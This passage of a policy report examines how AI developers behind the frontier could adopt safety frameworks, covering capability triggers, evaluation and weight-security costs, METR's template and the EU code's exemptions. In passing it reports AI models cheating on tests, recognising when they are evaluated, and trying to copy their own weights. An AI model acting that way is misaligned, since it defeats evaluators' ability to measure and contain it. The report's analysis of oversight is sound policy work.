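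### Which triggers hold up

Magic's training run is a good test of the different triggers because it used relatively little compute. GPT-3, the OpenAI model Magic uses for comparison, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Magic matched DeepSeek's base model with about half of that and then used ten times as much for a larger run, or roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A pre-frontier developer that relied only on that compute threshold could overtake every open base model without reaching it. Naver's old rule was based on performance, but its suggestion to use compute as the measure of performance would have had the same flaw.

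A benchmark score does reflect better training methods. Magic's single coding test is too narrow for a company worried about biological risks, but using a capability threshold is sound, and METR includes a general one in its template for pre-frontier developers. The larger problem is that if one training run can take a firm from an unremarkable model to one that beats all its open competitors, a score measured at the end of the run gives no warning. A firm with 47 employees would then have to pause development while it designed its evaluations, which gives it a strong reason to interpret the rule in its own favor. It would do better to set the threshold low and check the score partway through training.

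G42's comparison with a tested model is probably the best of the four for a firm with some money. It concerns the dangerous ability itself, and the firm needs expensive tests only when the cheap ones leave doubt. A very small firm might struggle with this, because it needs someone who knows which benchmarks are relevant and whose test results to trust. Such a firm could start with Magic's trigger and add one cheap biology benchmark.

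### What happened to the firms cannot settle much

None of the four firms is known to have delayed or withheld a model because of its framework. Their models may not have come close enough to a threshold, or a firm may have held one back without announcing it. The documents show that even a firm with a few dozen staff can write a framework, but not whether writing one changed what the firm later did.

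Outside help is just as hard to judge. Cohere had reviewers from two civil society organisations and still came last in SaferAI's scoring. Those reviewers may have improved the parts on discrimination and privacy, which earn few points on a checklist for severe risks. They may also have disagreed with leaving severe risks out, but the company decides what its framework covers.

These four firms were also unusually willing to publish. If a company gave up halfway through writing a framework, or its lawyers stopped it, there would be no public record of its attempt, but it could explain far better than these four what help was missing.

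## What holds firms back: their own accounts and the cost of the work

Nobody seems to have published a survey of developers without a safety framework about what is stopping them from writing one. The existing accounts come from responses to official consultations, a questionnaire about safety practices in general, and companies' public statements. Industry groups made some of the most detailed complaints, and most of the large companies without a framework did not answer the questionnaire.

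### What firms say

Small firms' representatives complain mainly about paperwork. In November 2024, ACT | The App Association, a trade association for app developers, responded to the first draft of the EU's code of practice. It argued in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that extensive documentation could burden small and medium-sized firms disproportionately. It asked for ready-made templates, permission to black out trade secrets, and duties scaled to a firm's size and its model's risk. It also proposed measuring success by the share of each form that regulators' templates had already filled in.

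A lobby group has an interest in making any new duty sound heavy, and these comments were about general documentation, not safety frameworks. App developers also tend to build on other companies' models, so few of them would need a framework. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to their opening statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Still, the request for templates was reasonable, and METR (2025) has since met part of it by putting a template with sample wording into the public domain, so drafting the document is now easier than the rest of the work.

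Firms that build products on open models have a more practical complaint about safety tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models, lists obstacles identified by the AI Alliance, an industry group: the tools are new, many duplicate one another, and they often don't work together, which adds to development time and cost. Closed models usually come with some content filters, but a company that downloads an open model has to assemble its own. A pre-frontier developer would recognise this problem, but better filters would not help it decide what its model must never be able to do.

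The Future of Life Institute came closest to surveying developers that lack a safety framework. For its 2026 index, it sent nine large developers 34 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Four of the nine had no published framework at the time, and only one of those four, Z.ai, replied. None of the survey's headings concerns costs or obstacles, so even a full set of replies might not have explained much about what holds these firms back.

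Some companies appear to be waiting for their government. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek deferred to official guidance, and described this as "complete passivity" when applied to highly advanced AI. That is a critic's interpretation, not a reason the companies gave. Waiting can make sense for a firm that expects detailed rules, because a private promise might soon conflict with them. But until those rules exist, engineers can't use them to decide which tests to run before an upcoming launch. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shows that a Chinese developer can write its own limits in the meantime.

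Other companies disagree about the danger. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk, which fits Mensch's remarks about rivals' "negligence". Cohere objected more narrowly that research on catastrophic risks was too immature to build on. Free tests and a grant would not have addressed either company's objection.

### What the work demands

The EU code contains the most detailed public list of what a developer needs to carry out a safety framework. It applies to models with systemic risk, so many pre-frontier developers will never have to meet all of it, but it is still useful for estimating what the work would cost.

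Firms first need qualified people. The code gives three signs that someone is qualified to test a model for severe risks: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. These are indications, not strict requirements, but the team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. A programmer who can test for cyberattacks is not enough to test for biological risks.

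Such people are expensive. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for technical staff. The EU's AI Office offers senior staff $52,000 to $109,000 and the UK's AI Security Institute $126,000 to $175,000. METR offers $200,000 to $340,000. Senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies get $241,000 to $422,000, and a few roles exceed $724,000, excluding shares. METR advertised one job, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000, which is above its range in that comparison. A start-up that wants an experienced evaluator has to compete with these employers.

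The evaluators then have to draw out what the model can do. Under the code, they must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. Computing power matters as much as skill. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers gave AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps, far more computing per task than most tests allow. They measured computing in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

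A small token budget can therefore make a capable model look harmless. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a firm behind the frontier may be able to stop testing sooner, once it has checked that its model's score has stopped rising.

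The price of running an evaluation varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a platform where developers share models, collects figures for many public benchmarks. One group spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agent benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. Testing a single agent on PaperBench, in which it tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. These benchmarks mostly measure ordinary skills such as coding and web browsing, but a dangerous-capability evaluation of similar length would probably cost about as much.

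A single run is also unreliable. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts at the same task. Running each of the nine benchmarks eight times would raise the bill for all nine models from $40,000 to about $320,000. That is prohibitive for a university group that wants to compare every leading model, but a developer testing only its own model would pay about $36,000.

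Trials with human volunteers cost much more. Roberts-Gaal, Righetti and Torres (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. Between June and August 2025, 153 people attempted the tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. The models helped somewhat with individual steps but made no significant difference to whether people completed all three core tasks. METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million and says four people spent more than a year setting up and running the study.

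These trials are hard to fit into a launch schedule, even for a company that can afford them. Volunteers spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and companies released four new frontier models during the study. METR notes that a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Even an ordinary evaluation could take up that whole period, since the EU code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for one.

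Some tests require knowledge that nobody should publish freely. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, announced a biology benchmark in *Latest from the FMF* but held back the data until it had reviewed whether they could help an attacker. This is sensible, but a newcomer may know that a good test exists and be unable to run it. In cybersecurity, the head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a test built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same flaws.

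Protecting the weights is probably the largest expense, and the hardest to estimate. Under the EU code, a developer should be able to resist an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the operation. The group already has major tools for attacking computer systems but no access to the company. RAND's SL3 should stop attackers close to this level. The code also requires protection against insiders, including AI models that try to copy their own weights.

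To meet that standard, a company must register every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, restrict entry to data centres, check the backgrounds of staff and hire people to test its systems by attacking them. It also needs a security team that responds to alerts. There seems to be no public estimate of what it costs to reach SL3. RAND concluded only that, if AI improves quickly, adequate security will take far more investment than companies were on course to make. The attacker's million euros is a poor guide to the company's costs, because the attacker pays for one operation and the company must pay for protection every year.

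A firm can buy some of this protection from others, as Cohere did when it used another company's platform to get US government approval. The code also drops the security requirement for a model weaker than one anyone can already download. A developer that plans to publish its weights needs to guard them only until the release. But it spends those weeks testing whether the release is safe, and a theft would put the weights in someone else's hands before it had decided whether to publish them.

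The code's suggestions for work after launch include rewarding people who report problems and searching online forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies that run their own chatbots can look for misuse in their logs, while those that publish their weights have to rely much more on outside reports. There are no public figures for the cost of monitoring at a small developer.

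Finally, someone must be able to stop a launch. The code's standard arrangement is a board committee that oversees risk and a senior executive who monitors it and does not also run research or products. A small company can manage with one board member and one executive. This costs little, but it may be the hardest item for a young laboratory to accept, because its founders often run the research themselves and would be hiring someone who could overrule them.

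### A year's budget for a laboratory of 60 people

In October 2025, Reflection AI had 60 staff, $2 billion in new funding and no frontier model, according to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*. Suppose a lab of that size wanted to do most of the safety work itself before its first model reached the frontier.

It might hire four evaluators, enough to cover biology, cybersecurity, elicitation and test engineering. It would also need an executive responsible for risk and perhaps five security staff, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. These staff numbers are assumptions. The salaries are the published ranges above, except for the executive's. That figure is what leading companies pay policy and legal staff in Europe, and it is probably too low.

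The computing estimates assume two rounds of testing a year. Each round includes the nine agent benchmarks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the number in one of the UK institute's analyses, at 50 million tokens per task. Hugging Face lists prices from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens, depending on the model. At those prices, one pass through the cybersecurity tasks costs between about $400 and $58,500. The lower estimate in the table assumes one pass at the lowest price, and the higher estimate assumes eight passes at the highest. A laboratory would run its own model on its own or rented chips, so these prices only approximate what it would pay.

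| Item | Assumption | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Four people at $200,000 to $503,000 | $0.8 million to $2.0 million |
| Executive responsible for risk | One person at $199,000 to $290,000 | $0.2 million to $0.3 million |
| Computing for tests | Two rounds, with one to eight passes each | $0.01 million to $1.0 million |
| Trial with human volunteers | None, or one like the 2025 study | $0 to $1.9 million |
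| Security staff | Five people at $241,000 to $422,000 | $1.2 million to $2.1 million |
| Other security needed for SL3 | Equipment, software and outside reviews | No public figure |
| Outside evaluators | One independent test per model | No public figure |
| Monitoring after release | Reports, rewards and searches for misuse | No public figure |
| **Total of the known items** | | **$2.2 million to $7.3 million** |

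The true total would be higher, perhaps much higher, because three figures are missing and base salaries exclude taxes, benefits and shares. Even so, the upper total is less than 0.4% of what Reflection AI had just raised. Staffing is a bigger problem. The laboratory would need ten specialists, equal to one in six of its staff, and would have to recruit most of them from outside its usual field.

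A poorer firm would find this work harder to afford. Magic, with 47 employees, spent about 4 million dollars on its larger training run in 2026. The cheapest version of this budget would cost more than half as much as that run, and the most expensive would cost nearly twice as much as the run. A start-up with ten employees would have to double in size to do the work. Most of these costs don't depend on the firm's size. A trial with volunteers, for example, costs much the same whoever made the model.

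Older estimates of the cost of regulation don't help much with this budget. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to 400,000 euros to make an AI system or model comply with the EU's AI Act, and up to 17% in added development costs. Those estimates cover the act's duties in general, so using them to price a safety framework would overstate the cost for a firm that only needs a few cheap tests and badly understate it for one that needs SL3.

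### Too few testers

A firm without its own evaluators could hire outsiders, but they are overstretched. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers say some of them now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often share a single connection to the model, so they reach its usage limits before they can run a large test. Models have also started to cheat on tests and to recognise when someone is evaluating them, which makes the results harder to interpret.

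Tests have become more expensive because they have become more realistic. Researchers found ways to cut the cost of multiple-choice exams by a factor of a hundred or more while ranking models almost the same way, but the best comparable saving for tests of agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Hugging Face reports that many evaluators already cannot afford the tests, and that the group behind the nine benchmarks has paused tests of new models to work on reliability. Token prices may keep falling, but the UK institute's results suggest that testers will need more tokens as models improve.

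Governments want the same specialists. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety rules urged the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and to copy British recruitment methods, which include higher pay and trips to California to approach candidates. They warned that much of the world's best talent would otherwise choose places such as the UK institute. METR similarly considers skilled organisers scarcer than money for human trials.

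The code seems to have been written with a shortage of outside evaluators in mind. A company that searches early for a qualified one and can't find one may go ahead without, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Small companies may also ask the AI Office for help, although the office itself has trouble hiring at the salaries it offers.

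Evaluators probably get to firms behind the frontier last, because an evaluator who has a few days and several frontier models to choose from has little reason to spend them on a weaker one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and have to "stay on their good side". In return for testing, a small developer could therefore offer what the leaders often withhold, such as several weeks with the model and no usage limits.

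### Money, knowledge, access and will

Lack of money is an obstacle for a start-up that has to pay for specialists out of a few million dollars, but it doesn't explain what holds back the well-funded laboratories. Turing Post reports that Reflection AI reached a valuation of 25 billion dollars in 2026 and signed two agreements for computing power, one worth up to 6.3 billion dollars and the other more than 1 billion. The upper total in the table is about a thousandth of the value of those agreements.

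Reflection AI also said, in its October 2025 funding announcement, *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, that it was investing in evaluations before release and in security research. A year later it published the weights of its first model, Beam. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that by the company's own figures Beam scored below the best Chinese models on a widely used test of agents. Reflection AI may have tested Beam thoroughly, but it still doesn't seem to have published a safety framework, and the price of writing one can't have been the reason.

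Rich and poor firms alike lack two kinds of knowledge, which call for different remedies. The first kind exists, such as how to draw out a model's full ability or run a trial with novices, but at most a few hundred busy people have it. A firm can hire or borrow one of them if it starts early. The second kind doesn't exist yet. Nobody can say reliably how much more likely an attack is if a model gets a given test score, and the UK institute still lists as an open question whether runs on a small budget can predict what a model would do with a large one. Even the best frameworks do poorly on risk analysis, so a newcomer's weak analysis is not good evidence that it didn't try. Cohere's objection is partly valid here, although it applied equally to the companies that went ahead.

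A firm may be unable to run a test because it lacks money or because it lacks access, and a grant helps only with the first. The grant could pay for more computing or another evaluator's salary, but not for biology data that its owners are withholding for safety reasons, or for an outside tester's time that somebody else has already booked. Connections matter more than money for gaining access. G42 had help from METR and SaferAI with its framework, and the large developers can pool their money for biology studies through their industry body. An unknown laboratory needs an introduction and some way of showing that it can keep dangerous material safe.

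That leaves lack of will, which outsiders can only infer. They can check whether a company has taken steps that would cost a large developer almost nothing, such as adapting a free template, naming an executive who can delay a launch and running a public benchmark. If a company can train a large model but has done none of these, a lack of money or knowledge is a poor explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports this reading for firms that do have a framework, because the gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where other companies' solutions are easiest to copy.

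Mistral is the clearest case of a firm that could publish a framework but hasn't. It tested Mistral Large 4's cybersecurity skill and arranged for outsiders to attack the model, so it has the staff to write down the point at which it would stop. Its leaders' public comments suggest that they don't think this is necessary. If Mistral has already given the EU's AI Office a framework in private, the only remaining obstacle is its unwillingness to publish it.

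Better evidence might persuade a company that sincerely doubts the risk, but a company that accepts the risk and sees no advantage in acting alone needs an incentive to act. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that where regulation is absent or unsettled, fear for a company's reputation is often the main motive for safety work. That motive is weak in a company that hasn't released anything, because the public doesn't know about it.

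Cost can also make a company less willing to do the work. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that because complying with the EU AI Act is expensive, firms have a reason to avoid as much of it as they can while technically obeying it. A firm might also exaggerate the cost of a safety framework because it doesn't want one, or lose interest after seeing an honest estimate. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart until someone offers to pay.

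## Lighter frameworks for firms behind the frontier

A firm well behind the frontier may not need ten safety specialists yet, but it needs a reliable way to tell when it will. Two public documents offer ways to do this. METR's template for pre-frontier developers has a firm run only cheap tests until one of its models reaches a set score. The EU's code of practice excuses a developer from some duties if its new model is no riskier than an older, acceptable one. The idea of starting with cheap tests is older than both documents. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites a May 2024 framework titled *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*.

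### METR's template, step by step

METR divides the template into two stages. A firm begins with light duties, mostly running public benchmarks, and keeps them for as long as three conditions hold:

- Its models score below a set level on tests of general ability. METR suggests a level behind the best models of early 2024.
- Its models score below a set level on tests related to particular dangers.
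- The firm has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

METR's example tests of general ability are well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A model has to stay below the limit on each test, so a poor score in mathematics does not make up for a high one in programming.

The tests for particular dangers relate more directly to the possible harm but still take few resources to run. METR leaves the limits blank and lists some scores from 2024 to help a firm set its own limits.

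| Test | What the model has to do | METR's reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Spot the error in a laboratory protocol (multiple choice) | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find errors in biological laboratory protocols | Human experts 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| eyeballvul | Find security flaws in software | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
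| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming-contest problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

METR advises setting each limit significantly below the scores of both the human experts and the reference models. Magic was less cautious and set its limit at 50% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

The condition about training data covers a danger that these tests can miss. A model trained on DNA sequences might help someone alter a virus even if it does badly on questions about laboratory procedure. A company that trains its chatbot on a drug maker's chemical data could therefore lose its light duties at once, whatever the chatbot's test scores. METR adds that specialised tools for biological design may need measures that the template doesn't contain.

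While all three conditions hold, the firm tests its most advanced model during development and again before release, and publishes the scores with the model. It also estimates how scores rise with computing power, a relationship called a scaling law, to forecast when a model will cross a limit. A named person or team shares the forecasts with the chief executive and the staff, and the firm discusses them with an outside auditor every three to six months. This stage does not require the firm to protect its model weights.

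The full duties begin as soon as one condition fails. Testers then try to rule out each danger by finding tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do but that this model can't, even after thorough elicitation. They can sometimes also use published test results from another model with comparable general abilities. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide which dangers the evidence rules out. For any danger that remains, the firm must add safeguards or stop.

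The firm then repeats the full tests at least every six months and whenever effective compute grows fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips, so a method that gets the same result with half the computing doubles the effective compute of a training run.

The firm may not release a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's abilities. If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the full tests, it must halt frontier development until it can.

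### From 44% to 53%

Suppose a firm sets its limit on ProtocolQA at 50%, below GPT-4o's 57.4% and the experts' 79%. Its first model scores 44%, is under the other limits, and has had no special training in biology, so the firm publishes the scores and releases the model.

Before training a second model, the firm forecasts its score. A small trial version, trained with a quarter of the first model's computing power, scored 35%, about 9 points below the first model. Each fourfold increase in computing therefore seems to add about 9 points. The limit is 6 points above the first model's score, so a model should reach it with about 2.5 times the first model's computing (4 to the power of 6/9). The firm plans to use four times the first model's computing, so it should expect a score of about 53%, which is above the limit.

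The second model scores 53%. That is lower than GPT-4o scored in 2024, and nobody would conclude from it that the model could help build a weapon. But the score exceeds the firm's own limit, so the firm's duties change.

| | First model (44%) | Second model (53%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Cheap public benchmarks | Full tests for dangerous abilities |
| People told of the result | Public, through the published scores | Chief executive, outside auditor and all staff at once |
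| Security | No requirement | Confirmed within four weeks, or frontier development halts |
| Condition for release | Scores below the limits | Security and safeguards that match the model's abilities |
| Next larger training run | Forecast of when a limit will be crossed | Safety case approved by a committee and an outside organisation |

If the full tests find nothing dangerous and security is adequate, the firm can release the second model. The template describes no way to return to the light duties other than changing the limits. If the second model used 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, the next full tests are due at 4 × 10^24 FLOP or after six months, whichever comes first.

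The example also shows that details a firm might forget to write down can matter a lot. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will get 45 or fewer right about 18% of the time. A firm should therefore set its limit some way below the level that worries it.

The number of attempts also matters, because GPT-4o's score is a consensus over 32 attempts. If the firm's 44% came from single attempts, and a consensus would have added seven points, the first model was already over the limit.

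The form of the questions also affects how cautious a score limit is. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used an open-ended version of the multiple-choice test ProtocolQA. Human experts scored 54% on it, so a 50% limit that is cautious on the multiple-choice test would be almost expert level on the open-ended one.

### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

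The EU code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a reference model instead of a fixed score. The developer makes this comparison for one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biology but not for cyberattacks.

If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its report to the EU's AI Office every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models are exempt from the rule on publishing summaries. The developer still has to do its own assessment of the model and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified.

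A reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have passed the code's full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the model, including its design, abilities and safeguards. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer can then make the comparison, which has three conditions:

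- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from differences too small to matter.
- The developer knows of no other difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A developer that is unsure of its measurements, or of the facts about the reference model, must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which the code does not quantify. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on ProtocolQA and the developer chooses a margin of five points. The second model in the example, which scores 53%, would pass this part of the comparison, although the same score triggers full testing under that firm's METR-style framework.

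A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that it is dangerous. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another reference or do all the work it had skipped. Six months is a long time for a model already in use.

The rule has two other weak points. First, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it properly, provided there are no grounds for thinking it unsafe, and such grounds are harder to find without testing. Second, small increases in capability could add up. If each new model is slightly more capable than the last and later becomes the reference for the next, the fifth could be much more dangerous than the first. A careful developer would keep comparing new models with the original one.

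A newcomer's larger difficulty is finding a reference model at all. Under the code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own earlier models, so an established company can use those, but a newcomer has none. It could test a rival's closed model through the rival's paid service, but scores alone are not enough. A developer is assumed to know enough about someone else's model only if it has everything needed for the full assessment, including the weights, which a rival has no reason to share.

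Published reports do not fill the gap. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against STREAM, a list of details that reports on chemical and biological benchmark tests should include. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for the ProtocolQA test. For any single test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. The fuller reports that companies send to the AI Office would be more useful, but competitors can't normally read them.

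An older open-weight model is a more realistic choice, since anyone can download and test it, but the newcomer may not know how its developer trained it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and process. The newcomer would have to argue that it still knows enough about the model, and allow a wider margin for what it doesn't know.

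METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (August 2025), a longer document for companies at the frontier, includes the same comparison rule. It follows the structure of the EU code, covering risk assessment, safeguards, standards for tests, monitoring of released models, reporting, responsibilities and updates to the framework. It has no light stage. For each risk, the company defines tiers of ability, at least one of them beyond its current models, and matches each tier with safeguards. The sample tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company also forecasts when it will reach the next tier, and runs light tests each time effective compute doubles and after each later phase of training. A November 2025 revision added the requirements of California's SB 53 and marked which law each passage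 comes from. In it, METR says that it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. A small firm could use the headings to see what it will eventually need, but most of the contents would be premature.

### No security duty for a weaker model

The code has a simpler exemption for security. A developer is exempt from protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weights.

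This exempts many firms. *BioTIER* cites a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. So a developer more than about four months behind the frontier will usually be behind at least one open model. For a start-up, the exemption removes what is probably the largest expense in a safety framework.

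The exemption resembles DeepSeek's lowest tier for releases but is narrower, because it affects only security. The developer still has to assess whether the model is safe to release.

The wording does not specify whether a model must be worse than the best open one overall or in every dangerous ability. A criminal would have a good reason to steal a model that is worse at almost everything but better at finding flaws in software. The comparison rule avoids this problem by treating each risk separately, and a sensible firm would apply the security exemption in the same way.

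The exemption also ends abruptly. Because published weights can't be recalled, it lasts until the firm's own next model overtakes the open model. Like Magic under its policy, the firm then needs strong security for weights that already exist. METR's template has a similar gap, since its first stage has no security requirement and its second allows only four weeks. A firm that forecasts its scores should use the forecast to start on security well before the tests require it.

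Tse and colleagues argue that a firm planning to publish its weights should start dangerous-capability evaluations at a lower level of ability than one that keeps its model closed. METR's pre-frontier template does not distinguish between the two. In the example, a firm planning to publish its weights might choose a limit of 40% instead of 50%, in which case its first model would already need full testing.

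A guide by Concordia AI and Z.ai is meant for developers of open-weight models in general, but it covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous area. This is to avoid burdening the many firms that publish weaker models.

### Limits from 2024, models from 2026

The reference scores in METR's template come from 2024, and open-weight models quickly overtook them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025, scored 76.9% on ProtocolQA. That is higher than o1-preview and about two points below human experts. The laboratory may have run the test differently from OpenAI, but this is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 20 points over GPT-4o.

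A firm that followed METR's advice would have set its limit well below GPT-4o's 57.4%. If it builds its product on R1, it will exceed that limit before it has trained anything.

It is harder to tell whether newer open models exceed a limit based on GPT-4o. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, in an update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but did not repeat the biology tests. RAND later gave biology tasks to AI agents based on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, among others, and *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, described the open-weight models as "getting scarily good". Concordia AI's monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025 is more reassuring. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, open-weight models roughly matched closed ones in most areas but scored notably lower in biology. However,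 a model that trails the best closed models of 2025 could still be far above the GPT-4o limit.

The other limits are also out of date. In the same monitoring report, four models beat human experts on BioLP-Bench. The top score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that METR suggests as an alternative to eyeballvul, had risen from 25% to 40% in a year. The limit for general ability must be out of date too, since METR set it below the level of the best models of early 2024, and open models now trail the frontier by only months.

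Many products already depend on such models. Liu and colleagues cite data showing that by late 2025, open models handled about a third of the text on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. Under METR's template as written, a company that adapts one of the stronger open models would have no light stage and would have to begin with the full duties, which could cost millions of dollars a year.

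The company could restore the light duties by raising its limits to just above the best open model, but then each stronger open model would loosen those limits, as with DeepSeek's tiers.

Such a company would do better to test what it has changed. If somebody has already run the full tests on the open model and found it acceptable, the company can use that model as its reference and check whether its own training has made the adapted version more dangerous. It should compare the two with their safeguards removed, since users can remove them. Tse and colleagues note that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the company also needs to check that its product still refuses dangerous requests. One thorough test of a popular open model could then serve hundreds of companies. If nobody has done that test, or if the result was bad, the company has no safe reference and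 can't use this method.

A firm that trains its own model from scratch should keep fixed limits but replace the outdated tests. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that, at least in theory, matter more for real risks. The collection that includes ProtocolQA already has a successor, LABBench2, which *K-Bench* (2026) describes as having open-ended tasks in more realistic settings.

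METR's template allows for such changes. A committee must approve them at least two weeks before they take effect, and the firm must keep a public log with links to earlier versions. The public can then see whether a firm changed a test because the test was out of date or because its model was about to fail.

### Weak tests, half-hearted testing and sudden jumps

Even an up-to-date benchmark measures danger only indirectly. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with artificial errors planted in them, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions how well these errors resemble real ones. An attacker could also look up the correct protocol. Scores can also suggest much more danger than has been proven. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, yet the 2025 trial with novices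 found no significant difference in whether people completed the core tasks.

A weak test can still help rule out a danger. A model that can't spot a planted error probably can't rescue a novice whose experiment has gone wrong, so a low score is some reassurance. A high score is much less informative, because a model may be good at the test and useless in a laboratory. METR's template therefore allows a firm to wait if its model scores low on benchmarks, and a high score leads only to better tests. The drawback is that false alarms are expensive for a small firm. METR reduces the expense a little by letting firms use easier tasks in the full tests, as long as a dangerous model would need to be able to do them.

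Besides considering scores, the developer must, under the EU code, look for new ways its model could cause harm and for other relevant differences. This guards against a weak test, but it depends on the developer searching thoroughly for findings that would give it more work.

A low score may also mean that the testers did not try very hard, or that the model refused to answer. OpenAI reports a biology test on which its released models scored about 0% because they always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. In the RAND test of agents, Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so their abilities were hard to judge. A firm that ran ProtocolQA on a cautious chatbot could stay below its limit for years without learning anything about what the model can do, so it needs to test a version that doesn't refuse.

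METR's template is weakest on elicitation in its first stage. It requires serious elicitation for tests of agents, if the firm uses any, but for question-and-answer tests it only permits methods such as step-by-step reasoning or repeated attempts where appropriate. Strong elicitation becomes compulsory in the second stage, which a firm may never reach if its early tests understate the model's capabilities. The EU code also requires good elicitation for the benchmarks in its comparison. Otherwise, a developer could test the reference model thoroughly and its own model carelessly, and conclude that its own was safer. A small firm can fix the template with little effort by requiring the same number of attempts for every model and counting a refusal as a failed test rather than a wrong answer.

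Forecasts help only while progress is smooth. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of its V3 model to reason, and R1 scored far above V3 on ProtocolQA. A firm that had forecast its scores from the computing used in earlier training runs would probably not have predicted this jump. Concordia AI found the same pattern more widely, with reasoning models far more capable than others but no safer.

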